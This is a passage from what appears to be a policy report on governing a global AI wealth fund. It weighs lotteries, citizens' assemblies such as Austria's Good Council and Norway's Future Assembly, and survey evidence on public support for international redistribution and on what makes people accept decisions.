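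The 2021 assembly offers some evidence for the worry. A committee of nine experts chose its question and speakers, and the committee's meetings dealt mainly with cutting emissions. The assembly's members said little about adapting to a hotter climate, although many came from countries that will have to. Almost a third of them had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet denial did not feature in the discussions. Curato and colleagues think the choice of evidence may partly explain how narrow the debate was. Members of a fund's assembly should at least be able to call their own experts, as Bummel and colleagues recommend, and to replace the staff.

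### Trustees, auditors and grant juries

A fund could use lotteries for jobs other than deliberating. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot, but in the fourth century BC it elected its generals and the treasurer of its military fund, presumably because those jobs needed skill. A global fund would likewise do better to choose the manager of its $7 trillion for skill than by lot, even if the manager only has to follow an index.

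California uses both screening and a lottery to choose the commission that draws its electoral districts. The state auditor picks three professional auditors by lot, and they narrow the applicants to 60. Leaders of the legislature may remove up to 24 names. A lottery picks the first eight commissioners from the remaining applicants, and those eight choose the last six. A fund could choose trustees in a similar way, with a mixed board of contributors and recipients removing names. No government could guarantee its candidate a seat, but each could help block a candidate it feared.

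A separate body that votes the fund's AI shares looks like a better place for ordinary people, and governments should not choose its members. If the share price fell, each member would lose only a small part of a dividend of about $25 a year. The members would still need good advice, because they would vote on technical questions such as whether a company should release a new model.

Drawing auditors by lot from a qualified list stops the people under audit from choosing a friendly one, and drawing projects by lot means that nobody can be sure of escaping an audit. Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to pick which local governments to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimated that a past audit cut later corruption by 8%. Audit lotteries may be the most useful kind for a fund that pays for projects in countries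 with weak courts, and they don't depend on whether people chosen by lot can represent the world.

Grant juries would need to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of people would support a clinic after hearing the case for it. The clinic would still lose a majority vote in about 23% of randomly chosen juries of 13, and in about 2% of juries of 101. A fund could use small juries for small grants and let rejected applicants try a second jury. Bummel and colleagues suggest that a charitable foundation could hold a global assembly on how to use its money. The OpenAI Foundation could hold one now without any government's permission.

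### Would states accept it?

Bummel and colleagues propose that the UN General Assembly set up global assemblies as advisory bodies, which it could do by majority vote. If an assembly had 100 seats, most governments would be voting for a body that included none of their citizens. They might agree if it only gave advice and if its members rotated, so that every country had a chance of a seat in later years. They would find it much harder to accept a body that divided trillions of dollars.

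*The Global Climate Assembly*, a book chapter, reports an argument that the United States might see a lottery-chosen body as less of a challenge to Congress than an elected world parliament, and that China might also find it easier to accept. But the United States would have about 4% of the seats, compared with 16.5% of the votes at the IMF, and China would have about 17% of the seats. American senators would probably doubt that members living in China could speak freely, and that doubt would be reasonable in a body that controls money.

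Guaranteed seats would help small states at the expense of equality between people. The table shows three ways to share out 1,000 seats.

| Country | By population | One for each UN member, the rest by population | Equal number for each UN member |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 176 | 143 | 5 |
| United States | 41 | 34 | 5 |
| Malawi | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Tuvalu | Almost certainly 0 | 1 | 5 |
| A Tuvaluan's chance of serving, compared with an Indian's | Equal | 1,000 times higher | 146,000 times higher |

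Guaranteeing every country one seat would cut an Indian's already tiny chance of serving by less than a fifth. Indians would lose more as a group, because their share of the votes would fall from 17.6% to 14.3%. Most of the 193 guaranteed seats would go to countries with small populations, and members from those countries could decide a close vote on whether to divide the money by country or by population.

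WCA's *Our Model*, a plan for a world citizens' assembly, divides the world into 171 regions of 38 to 40 million people without regard to national borders, and takes one member from each. This gives people an almost equal chance of being chosen and ensures that every part of the world has a member, though not every country. The regions are a draft and are too small, since each would need about 49 million people to cover everyone alive.

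Small states may care more about being heard than about having one vote in a thousand. The fund could give every country without a member the right to send a witness, who would speak to the assembly but not vote. Every person on Earth would still have the same chance of a seat.

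## How well do citizens' assemblies decide about money?

Most citizens' assemblies only give advice, and few have had their own money to spend. The closest case to a global fund is Austria's Good Council for Redistribution, whose 50 members gave away €25 million in 2024. The money came from Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress to a chemicals fortune who campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. Austria has no wealth or inheritance tax.

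### Giving away €25 million

The council met in Salzburg on six weekends between March and June. According to *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler, 2024), a report the council commissioned, Engelhorn moved the money into a trust account before the first meeting. The trust was legally binding, so she could not take the money back if she disliked the members' choices. That gave the council more power than almost any other citizens' assembly, since governments can usually ignore an assembly's advice.

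A few rules limited what the members could do with the money. They could not fund anything unconstitutional, hostile to life or degrading to people. They also could not give money to for-profit companies, political parties, themselves or anyone close to them.

*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the members made decisions. On the first weekend they agreed to work by consent. A member could agree to a proposal, raise a concern or make a serious objection. The group wrote concerns down and carried on, but stopped to resolve serious objections. Because time was short, a member could also have a serious objection recorded without blocking the proposal, and return to it later.

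Under a consent rule, a group seeks a proposal that nobody strongly opposes, which may not be the one most people like best. This protects minorities better than a majority vote. It also lets a stubborn member win concessions by threatening to delay the decision, although this was a small danger in a council whose members could not gain from the result.

The members spent most of the first two weekends hearing from experts on wealth, inheritance and tax, and from philosophers who spoke about fairness. They then split into groups on six subjects, including housing, health and the environment, and reported back to the full council as they went. On the last weekend they divided the money, mostly among projects that charities and campaign groups were already running. The 77 recipients got between €40,000 and €1.6 million each, with an average of about €325,000.

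The council paid each of its 50 members €1,200 a weekend. This came to €360,000, about 1.4% of what they gave away. The council also paid for childcare and interpreters. In a survey before the first meeting, every member who answered said the topic was an important reason for joining, and 43% said the pay was. One member told the researchers that she had said yes mainly because she loved Salzburg and the council covered the hotel, and that she became interested in the subject later.

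Fifty strangers therefore allocated in three months about two-thirds as much as the OpenAI Foundation granted in all of 2025. Whether they allocated it well is unknown, because nobody seems to have compared what the 77 gifts achieved with what a panel of experts, or a random draw among good charities, would have achieved with the same money.

### What taking part changed

The research on the council is about the members' knowledge and opinions. Disslbacher and colleagues registered their hypotheses before they began, so they could not pick the best-looking results afterwards. They compared members, volunteers who did not get a seat, and 1,002 Austrian residents who answered a survey. The members and the unsuccessful volunteers had all wanted to join, so differences between them should mostly come from taking part. Differences between the volunteers and the public show what kind of person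 volunteers.

| | Austrian public | Volunteers without a seat | Estimated effect of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the share of wealth that the richest 1% own | 9% | 14% | +31 points |
| Supports taxing both wealth and inheritances (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Agrees with the group's favourite design for both taxes (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.38 | +0.41 |
| Feels able to understand and influence politics (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.47 | −0.05 |

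Members learned a lot by the study's own measure. Just over 40% said the richest 1% own between 40% and 49% of Austria's wealth, which the researchers counted as the right answer. But economists disagree about the figure, and the same paper uses about 30% when it compares Austria with other countries. Some of the gain may therefore show only that members remembered the estimate their speakers preferred.

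The members also came to agree with each other. Of those who answered the final survey, 87% wanted a wealth tax that would leave the first €1 million untouched, and 77% wanted the same allowance for inheritances. Eight months later they still knew more than the other volunteers and held more similar views on the two taxes.

Council members' sense of political influence fell slightly, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference had disappeared after eight months, so it is a minor concern, but supporters of citizens' assemblies usually expect the opposite effect. Disslbacher and colleagues suspect that the fall was partly due to the council's lack of any link to government. The members had spent weeks on tax policy, which they had no power to change. An assembly whose charter gave it real power over a global fund might avoid that frustration.

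Self-selection shaped the assembly's opinions more than the meetings in Salzburg did. The volunteers already supported redistribution and wealth taxes more than other Austrians did, and they were more active in politics. Although the organisers set a quota for opinions on wealth, the members still ended up favouring the taxes more than the public did. An assembly for a global fund would probably attract people who like the idea of sharing AI wealth, and governments that lost money from its decisions would point this out.

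These results rest on 38 members, because 12 of the 50 did not answer both surveys. One person's answer can therefore move a percentage by almost three points. Haselmayer and Schindler looked at nine members who answered only the first survey. Seven were men, and eight had described themselves as interested in politics. If the members who stopped answering were those who disliked the outcome, agreement in the full council was lower than these percentages.

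### Did the organisers steer the result?

The Good Council was easy to criticise. Its goal, redistribution, was in its name, and its funder campaigned for the policies it would discuss. The council argued in nearly a quarter of its publications that large fortunes harm the economy and society. Most members came to favour an allowance of €1 million, a figure that was already on the council's website.

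Theine, Verita and Gartiser (2025), in *Über Reichtum berichten*, studied 162 articles and broadcasts about the council in 26 German-language outlets. They found that 17% of the arguments criticised the council's aim or procedure, and that this criticism was somewhat more common in conservative outlets. Much of the reporting was about Engelhorn and paid little attention to how the members reached their decisions.

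There are some good replies to the charge of steering. Engelhorn had no vote on the money, and facilitators with experience of other assemblies ran the meetings. Members' support for wealth taxes did not rise compared with that of volunteers who were not selected. Disslbacher and colleagues also asked about carbon taxes, unemployment benefits and tuition fees, which the council was not meant to affect, and found no change. If the speakers had been pushing members towards left-wing views in general, those answers should probably have changed too.

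The reply about wealth taxes is weaker than it looks, because the volunteers' average score was already 0.93 out of 1 and had almost no room to rise. The study also doesn't show whether members converged on the €1 million allowance because they discussed it or because the organisers had presented it to them first. Disslbacher and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effects of information, discussion and persuasion.

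A second council with a different team of experts would have helped to settle the question. If both councils had reached similar conclusions, that would suggest the choice of experts matters less than critics think. Paying another 50 members at Austrian rates would cost €360,000. That was a lot for a project with €25 million, but a fund that pays out billions could easily afford it, and a second council would make the fund's decisions much easier to defend.

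### Norway's panel on its oil wealth

In 2025 the Future Assembly (Framtidspanelet), a group of Norwegians chosen by lot, considered a question much closer to the one a global fund would face. Seven organisations, including Save the Children, the nature charity WWF and a think tank for long-term policy, asked the group how Norway could use its wealth to benefit "the world, ourselves and future generations", and how it should use its Oil Fund, now worth about $2.1 trillion.

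The assembly began in January with 66 members. Ten left after the first meeting, which was online, most citing work or health. No one left after the first in-person meeting, according to Pope's *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations and the world* (2025). The remaining 56 held eight sessions, only two of them in person, and finished in April. The assembly cost €430,000 according to Pope, while *What to do with 1.7 trillion euros?* (2025) gives a budget of about €324,000.

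Members voted anonymously on their proposals, and only those with more than 75% support became recommendations. Future Assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025) lists 19 of them. Four were about the Oil Fund:

- Parliament should reserve the money it takes from the fund for purposes such as schools, health, research and infrastructure, and not spend it on administration.
- The fund should set aside a fixed percentage for investments that help developing countries, and accept more risk and lower returns on them.
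- Parliament should write clearer rules for using the fund in wars, pandemics and other crises.
- The fund should move quickly to put 2% of its money into renewable energy. Reuters' *How should Norway spend its cash?* reported that it had invested only 0.1%.

The other recommendations included stronger defence, more research on pandemics, better roads and power grids, and more citizens' assemblies, which 89% of members supported.

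More than three-quarters of the members were willing to accept a lower return on some of their country's savings to help people in poorer countries. This is encouraging for a global fund, but their recommendation did not specify what percentage of Norway's fund to set aside. If 1% were set aside, and those investments earned two percentage points a year less than the rest, the cost would be about $420 million a year, or $75 per Norwegian. At 10%, it would be $750 per Norwegian. The members never voted on a figure like that, and some might have changed their minds if they had.

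Jonas Krogh, a 31-year-old member, told Pope that most members had expected to be very exact about how to spend the money. They gave up on this as the weeks went by. "We are not experts and we can leave these details to others," Krogh said.

The 75% threshold probably made the recommendations vaguer too. A proposal for a "drastic" increase in spending on renewable energy failed with 70.2% of the vote. It passed after the members removed the word "drastic". A broader proposal to lower the required return on the fund's sustainable investments got between 50% and 75%, so it did not become a recommendation. A high threshold shows which ideas have wide support, but it also encourages wording that few people could object to.

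The assembly also avoided many of the hard choices. Its recommendations would raise spending on defence, infrastructure, research, green industry and global health. The members wrote that Norwegians might have to get used to living with a little less, but they did not name any programmes to cut.

People chosen by lot can make harder choices when the organisers give them a budget to balance. In 2014 the city of Melbourne asked 43 residents and business owners to advise on a ten-year financial plan worth about A$5 billion. They recommended raising the city's property tax faster than inflation, spending less on new construction and selling property the city did not need. The council adopted most of their advice. The members would pay the higher tax themselves, so this is good evidence that an assembly can accept a cost. But they all lived or worked in one city and would share the benefits.

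As in Austria, the Norwegian organisers had views of their own. Asking how Norway can benefit the world assumes that it should, and several of the seven organisations work on aid or the environment. But they had no say over the speakers. Cathrine Skar, of the non-profit that ran the meetings, told Pope that many of the recommendations did not reflect the sponsors' positions. The calls for a stronger army and better conditions for business support this.

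### What Norway did with the advice

The government did not respond to the Future Assembly directly. Andreas Bjelland Eriksen, the climate minister, told Norwegian television that the assembly was "exciting" and that Norway needed more of them. Knut Kjær, the first head of the Oil Fund, was impressed by the members but disappointed by the press coverage. Pope, whose article is the main source for these reactions, advises an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, so the article is unlikely to leave out any successes.

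Even the sponsors, who had promised to promote the recommendations, were selective. *Lytt til folkepanelene, ta vare på mennesker og miljø* (2025), a statement from Framtiden i våre hender, one of the seven sponsors, chooses three of the 19 recommendations to work on: lower consumption, an official who speaks for future generations, and more citizens' panels. None of the three is about the Oil Fund. The statement also says that such panels cannot replace elected politicians, who have to answer for their decisions.

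A year later there was no sign that the fund had changed its approach. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) still gives the fund's objective as the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. The assembly had also wanted stricter ethical standards for the companies the fund invests in, but six months after it reported, parliament suspended the fund's power to exclude companies on ethical grounds. *The Norwegian Future Panel* (Ohren, 2026), an entry in a database of public participation, mentions the 19 recommendations and their five themes under outcomes and effects, but no change in policy. Ohren, who was on the board that advised the assembly on its methods, would have had good reason to mention one.

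### The global assemblies of 2021 and 2026

Neither of the two global assemblies had money to allocate. The 100 members of the 2021 assembly on climate change met online for 68 hours and wrote a "People's Declaration", which organisers presented at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Among other things, it called for adding a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and for laws against "ecocide", the large-scale destruction of nature.

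Of the two assemblies, only the 2021 one has a detailed evaluation by university researchers, led by Nicole Curato. Besides the problems they found with recruitment and the narrow choice of evidence, language was a serious difficulty. The meetings ran largely in English, and many members relied on their local host to interpret for them. Waiting for an interpreter can double the length of a conversation, so the 68 scheduled hours allowed for much less discussion than that. Members who spoke no English also had to place a lot of trust in their hosts, because they could not check what the hosts told the others. An assembly that decided about money would need professional interpreters.

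Nobody seems to have traced any government's decision to the People's Declaration, and the citizens' assembly had no formal place in the Glasgow talks. The UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean and healthy environment in July 2022, but the citizens' assembly may have had little to do with it. Campaigners had worked for that right for many years, and the UN's Human Rights Council had already recognised it in October 2021, when the citizens' assembly was only just starting.

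The 105 members of the 2026 assembly met twice a week for seven weeks, 42 hours in all. Their question was what to change in the way people grow, share, eat and use food so that everyone has enough and the climate is harmed less (Global Assembly, *22 Calls to Action*). Most public information about the results comes from the organisers. For example, Rich Wilson, who wrote *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026), works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the groups behind the assembly.

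According to Wilson, each of the 22 proposals won at least 85% support. Members found the one on farm subsidies hardest to agree on. Most governments pay more to farms that produce more, and the members wanted at least three-quarters of the money to reward sustainable farming instead. Neither global assembly has come closer to dividing a budget, although the money belonged to governments that had not asked for advice.

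Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming together rose by 29 percentage points during the meetings, and some of the people who changed their minds came from communities that raise livestock. "Nobody engineered that," Wilson writes. Wilson may be right, but the figure alone can't prove it. The Austrian study compared members with similar people who had not taken part, while this figure only compares members' views before and after the meetings. The rise could have come from good arguments, a one-sided choice of speakers or the wish to agree with friendly people on a video call.

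The 85% figure also needs careful interpretation. Members had 42 hours for 22 proposals, or less than two hours per proposal, including time spent listening to experts. If the assembly dropped its less popular ideas along the way, as Norway's did, high support for the rest was almost guaranteed.

The organisers want the proposals to influence the UN climate talks, and a coalition that includes Brazil, the host of the 2025 summit, has endorsed the process. The next summit, in Turkey in November 2026, opened with a day on food, farming and health but ended with little action on food systems (Gustin 2026, *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems*). One summit less than a year after the assembly is an early and rather harsh test of its influence, since governments that could not agree on food among themselves were unlikely to do so at the request of 105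 people.

The Austrian Good Council's decisions took effect because the money was already in a trust account. Neither global assembly had anything similar, and both, like the Norwegian assembly, depended on politicians who had not promised them anything.

### A global assembly on AI

No global citizens' assembly on AI appears to have met by December 2026, despite several plans. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, published five options for involving citizens around the world, including an independent global assembly, local discussions in many countries, and adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects.

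Some smaller efforts have gone ahead. In 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the European Union's Council, asked 60 residents chosen by lot what the EU should do about AI. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, and researchers at Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about AI chatbots. Meta's forum was larger than either global assembly, but it covered four countries, and Meta chose the subject despite having an interest in the answers.

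None of these groups discussed how to share AI wealth. The Collective Intelligence Project has surveyed people about this, and two-thirds wanted a global AI fund to pay cash directly. But people answering a survey give their first reaction, without hearing what the payments would cost or how the same money could improve epidemic warning.

Cost probably isn't holding an assembly back, since the 2021 assembly cost only about $1 million. It is harder to find someone with power over AI wealth who will promise to act on the assembly's answer. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance would be an obvious place to present that answer, but it cannot bind anyone and has no fund to divide. AI companies have money, but their employees and critics would both want to know who wrote the assembly's question.

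### Dividing money between the members' own countries

People chosen by lot seem able to agree on principles, and Melbourne's panel suggests that they can face costs when given a budget. The Good Council shows that they can also divide a sum of money into grants without falling out. However, its members could not benefit from their decision. Even shared among all Austrians, the €25 million would have come to less than €3 each.

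A global assembly that chose a formula for dividing AI wealth would decide how much its own members' countries received. Suppose it had 100 members, drawn in proportion to population, and $1 trillion to divide. It could pay everyone $120, or pay $286 to each person in poor countries and $71 to everyone else. About 23 members would come from countries that gain from the second option, and 77 from countries that lose. If they all voted for their own country's interest, equal payments would win by 77 to 23, which would pass even Norway's 75% threshold.

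The most important untested question is whether members would vote that way. The Norwegian result suggests that many people would accept a loss to help the poor, but its participants came from one of the richest countries in the world and were never shown what it would cost them. A member from Brazil or Indonesia, where many people are poor but the country as a whole would lose under the second option, could reasonably disagree.

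A member's own stake would be small. An American would lose $49 by choosing the formula that favours the poor. But the United States as a whole would lose about $17 billion, and Ethiopia would gain about $23 billion. Governments would care about sums like these even if the members did not, and some would put pressure on members or their families. A secret ballot would help, but the Good Council's consent rule would not, because a single member under orders from home could hold up the decision with a serious objection.

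The Austrian ban on paying oneself does not carry over easily either. It would work for choosing clinics or research projects, because members could stay out of votes on grants to their own countries. It would fail for a formula that divides money among countries, because the formula would affect every member's country.

Testing how people behave in this situation would be fairly cheap. A foundation could put $25 million into a trust and invite 100 people from ten countries, some rich and some poor, to divide it between those countries. Two panels could do this separately, with different experts and half the money each, and researchers could compare both with volunteers who did not get a seat. The $25 million is about 0.015% of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. It would be too little to tempt most governments to interfere, so the test would show what members do when they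 are left alone. A larger test would be needed before anyone trusted the method with billions.

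## What would make people accept the decision?

No matter who chose the formula for dividing AI wealth, most people would have no part in the choice, and many would get less than they hoped for. Legitimacy covers both whether people accept the choice and whether they have good reason to, and these can differ. A fund that used up its capital to send out large cheques might be very popular, while a careful and fair fund might go unnoticed or be hated. Surveys and experiments can measure only whether people accept a decision.

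### Three grounds for accepting a decision

People may accept a decision because they had a say in it, because the procedure was fair, or because the results are good. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Each way of allocating AI wealth relies mainly on one of them.

| Method | Main ground | Why people might still object |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | Good results | Managers and ministers make nearly all the choices |
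| Participatory budgeting | A say | Few people vote, and organised groups can win |
| Quadratic funding | A say, through gifts | Richer givers count for more |
| Sortition | Fair procedure | Almost nobody gets a seat |
| Citizens' assembly | Fair procedure | Outsiders did not hear the evidence |
| Bargaining between states | A say, through governments | Many governments do not answer to their people |
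| Global dividend | Good results | Recipients do not choose the amount |

People can judge Norway's fund by its three decades of growth, but a new global fund would have no results yet. In its first years, people would have to accept it because of its procedure, the say it gave them, or the reputation of whoever ran it.

### What 1,041 people wanted from a global fund

The most direct evidence about a global AI fund comes from a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, conducted it with the Windfall Trust.

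The answers about cash look contradictory. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services such as health care and housing, and only 10% chose cash. But 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash directly to people, and just 9% wanted it to pay for government grants or better public services.

The organisers suspect that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. Other answers fit this explanation. When asked whether they trusted their government to do what is right, 56% said they distrusted it and 27% said they trusted it. The most common worries about an AI wealth fund were corruption (48.7%) and government interference (32.2%). But the survey did not test the explanation, and the two questions were about different things. Someone could trust the local hospital and still doubt that a distant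 global body could run one. Asking whether people would choose services run by a charity would help settle the question.

For a fund that was just starting, 52% of respondents preferred a small team of experts, but 69% preferred a large representative council once the fund reached global scale. When asked how to choose the council's members, 48% said mainly for expertise, 34% by election and 11% by government appointment. These preferences are hard to combine, since a council of 500 economists would be large and expert but not representative. California chooses its districting commission by screening applicants for ability and then holding a lottery, which comes fairly close to what respondents seem to want. However, at most about 7% of them can have chosen a lottery, and the survey may not have offered one.

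Respondents also preferred sharing the money by need to sharing it equally. When money is short, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. This is hard to reconcile with their most common reason for sharing the money, that AI is built on shared human knowledge (46%). If everyone helped create AI, everyone has an equal claim, which suggests an equal dividend. Another 32% saw the money as compensation for lost jobs, which would direct it to displaced workers, including many in rich countries.

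The survey is a weak guide to world opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Respondents were more urban and more used to digital tools than most people, and 67% were under 35. The average country had 16 respondents. Nobody without reliable internet access could take part, which excluded most of the people the fund would pay first. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three points, so the 52% for an expert team may not be a majority. The Windfall Trust also has an interest in the results because it exists to develop a fund of this kind, although the Project published its data and methods.

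### Would people in rich countries share?

A global fund would also need the consent of people in the countries where the money is. Researchers have run much larger surveys there about sending money abroad, though not about AI.

Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries and, in more detail, 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They told the second group about a "Global Climate Scheme", in which companies would buy a limited number of permits to emit carbon and every adult on Earth would receive an equal share of the proceeds. They also told them that a typical person in their country would lose money, and 76% of the Europeans and 54% of the Americans still supported the scheme.

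People may say yes to such a question only because it makes them look generous or costs them nothing. Fabre and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- **Hidden answers.** One group saw three policies and another saw the same three plus the climate scheme. People said only how many they supported, so nobody revealed a view on any one policy. The second group's average was higher by 0.62, which implies that 62% backed the scheme. Asked openly, 65% did, and the gap could be chance.
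- **A petition.** The researchers said they would report the number of signatures to the head of state's office. Support did not change significantly in the United States, and fell by 7 points to 69% in Europe.
- **Elections.** People chose between two invented political platforms, only one of which included the scheme. That platform won 60% of Europeans and 58% of Americans who were not Republicans.
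- **Arguments.** Some Americans first read six arguments against the scheme and three for it. Their support was 11 points lower than that of people who had read none, which left it at about half.

The hidden answers are good evidence that people were not lying to look kind. The 11-point drop is more worrying for a global fund, because a real campaign against the fund would last for months, and AI companies or their investors could pay for it.

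Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia, to test whether people support international redistribution only because it feels good and would stop if the policy became real. Fabre first invited some respondents to pledge part of a possible lottery prize to a tree-planting charity. Support for the climate scheme was 3 points higher in this group, whereas it should have been lower if people backed the scheme only to feel generous.

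Fabre also told a random half of the respondents about real negotiations over global taxes and aid. The share who thought large transfers to poor countries were likely rose by 7 points, from 33%, and support for global policies rose by about 1 point. This is a weak test, since most people still thought the transfers unlikely and nobody actually had to pay.

The support seems sincere but not very strong. Few people mentioned global inequality when Fabre asked open questions about their concerns. When respondents split the proceeds of a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave poor countries 17.5% on average, a little less than an even share of 20%. The typical respondent underestimated their own country's support for the climate scheme by 16 points, and politicians may misjudge their voters too.

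Sharing AI wealth could cost people much less than they have already accepted in surveys. Fabre told Americans that the climate scheme would cost the average person $90 a month, and 49% accepted it. The formula favouring poor countries would cost each American $49 of a $1 trillion payout. But Americans might feel that AI profits belong to them more than carbon permits do. There seems to be no survey on whether Americans would give up AI money they could otherwise keep.

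### Accepting a decision you lose by

People who get the decision they want seldom care how it was made, so the useful experiments look at those who don't. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish people whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read a fictional story in which the country decided the opposite of what they wanted. The stories differed in whether parliament or a referendum decided, and in whether a citizens' assembly had given advice first. People rated how willing they were to accept the result, from 0 to 10. The averages below are calculated from the published estimates.

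| Who made the final decision | No assembly | Followed the assembly | Overruled the assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Referendum | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

An assembly made people on the losing side somewhat more willing to accept parliament's decision, but only if parliament did what the assembly advised. A referendum helped more, with or without an assembly. This agrees with the Afghan and Indonesian experiments, in which villagers were happier after a secret ballot than after a meeting. The gains came mainly from people who did not trust politicians, which is encouraging for a fund that would have to serve many such people. However, Ireland is a favourable place for this test because its assemblies are well known, and reading about an imaginary decision is very different from losing real money.

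Asking an assembly for advice and then ignoring it may be worse than never asking. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* describes an experiment with 3,102 Belgians in which, compared with having no assembly, an assembly raised political support if the government adopted its advice and lowered support if it did not. Germann and colleagues found no such harm. The Belgian study measured support for the political system more broadly, which may explain the difference. Either way, a fund gains little from an assembly whose advice it does not intend to follow.

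A referendum on a global fund is the method most likely to get the losing side to accept the decision, but it could also produce the result that does least for the poorest. If everyone voted for their own country's interest, equal payments would easily beat a formula favouring the poor, just as they would in an assembly.

Most outsiders know little about who sits in an assembly. In *Fair Enough?* (2024), Paulis, Pilet and colleagues tested whether finding out changes people's willingness to accept its recommendations, using the climate assembly that Luxembourg's government called in 2022. They randomly split 2,250 residents into seven groups. Six groups each read one true fact comparing the members with the population, and the seventh read none. For example, one group read that 53% of both the members and the population had only Luxembourg citizenship, and another read that 80% of the members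 were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the public. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one.

None of the six facts made a significant difference on average, but their effects depended on what people already thought of the assembly. Learning that citizens and foreigners were there in the right proportions raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4 among people who had been doubtful or neutral. Among people who had liked the idea, acceptance fell when they learned that the assembly had too few members with less education, too many government supporters or too many people with green views. Twelve comparisons would produce about one false positive by chance. Paulis and colleagues found four effects, all in the direction they had predicted, so the pattern is probably real, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

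Publicity about a global fund's assembly is likely to help people accept its decision only if the members are balanced in opinions as well as in age and sex. Austria's Good Council would have been open to criticism on this point, because its members favoured wealth taxes more than the public did.

**Liking the outcome.** *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up survey in which 1,777 residents rated five of the Luxembourg assembly's proposals, such as lower speed limits and fewer farm animals. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.88 points more acceptance, partly because the two questions were nearly the same. People's opinion of the procedure mattered only if they disliked the proposals, in which case those who thought well of assemblies were more willing to accept them. The survey cannot show whether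 the good opinion or the willingness came first. *Losers' consent in a deliberative assembly* notes that acceptance also depends on getting one's way when experts or referendums decide.

Publicizing an assembly seems to do little by itself to change people's beliefs. Suiter, Saude and McNally, in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy*, had people in five European countries read about an invented assembly. For most of the 5,556 participants, this barely changed their beliefs about whether climate policy is harmful or useless, though some sceptics' beliefs changed more.

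*Citizens' Assemblies*, a report by Policy Exchange, a British think tank that opposes wider use of them, found that when a public vote followed an assembly, voters rejected the assembly's recommendation 58% of the time. It also found that assemblies were usually more progressive than the public. Governments put only a few assembly proposals to a vote, mostly contested ones, so the 58% figure may not apply to assemblies in general. Some defeats were also narrow. In 2005, 58% of voters in British Columbia backed an assembly's plan for a new voting system, but it failed because the government had required 60%.

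Most of these effects are smaller than one point on an eleven-point scale. A good procedure can make a loss easier to accept, but it cannot make people accept a formula that they think takes what is rightfully theirs.

### Must legitimacy come through states?

Policy Exchange argues that only Parliament has the legitimacy to decide contentious questions. On the global version of this view, a fund gets its right to decide from governments, which people can hold to account at home. The philosopher John Rawls defended a related view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), that justice between countries is a matter between peoples, each running its own institutions. He thought rich peoples must help poor peoples until the poor ones can run decent institutions, but do not owe every person on Earth an equal share.

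Unlike a survey or a lottery, a government can sign a charter, change its laws to carry it out, and lose office if voters dislike the result. It can also refuse on behalf of people who want to keep their own way of life. A fund that answered directly to humanity, rather than through governments, might in practice answer to its staff.

The opposing view is that the money is owed to individuals, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, so individuals must be able to authorise how it is divided. A dictator's signature is not evidence that the dictator's subjects accept an agreement. Buchanan and Keohane argued in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that weak states often have little real choice about joining international bodies. They concluded that the consent of democratic states matters but is not enough, and that an institution must also avoid serious injustice, do better than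 the available alternatives and keep to its own stated aims.

Public opinion partly supports each side. In the 20-country survey, a democratic world assembly on climate had majority support everywhere except the United States, where 48% were in favour. According to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research agency, respondents were asked about an assembly elected by every adult in the world, with one vote each. Among people with an opinion, 58% of Americans and 71% of Europeans wanted countries' votes to be weighted by population in bodies such as the UN and the IMF, where governments would still cast the votes.

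Opinion on who should receive the money depends heavily on how the question is asked. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports that 73.5% of people in rich countries would support giving 0.5% of national income to governments of poor countries, and 70.7% would support giving it directly to people there. When Fabre asked people to judge several channels side by side, 51% called unconditional payments to governments a "wrong way" to reduce poverty, but only 21% objected if governments had to spend the money on poverty programmes. Unconditional cash for every household also divided people, with 33% against. Cash for parents, disabled people and the elderly was the most popular option. People seem to decide first whether to help, and to care about the channel once they have to compare several. Most accept a role for governments as long as the money comes with conditions.

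Governments and people could share the decision through a double majority. Switzerland changes its constitution only if most voters and most cantons (its regional states) agree. A global charter could require the consent of most governments and of a body that represents people in proportion to population, such as a large assembly chosen by lot. Neither a group of small states nor a few large countries could change the formula alone.

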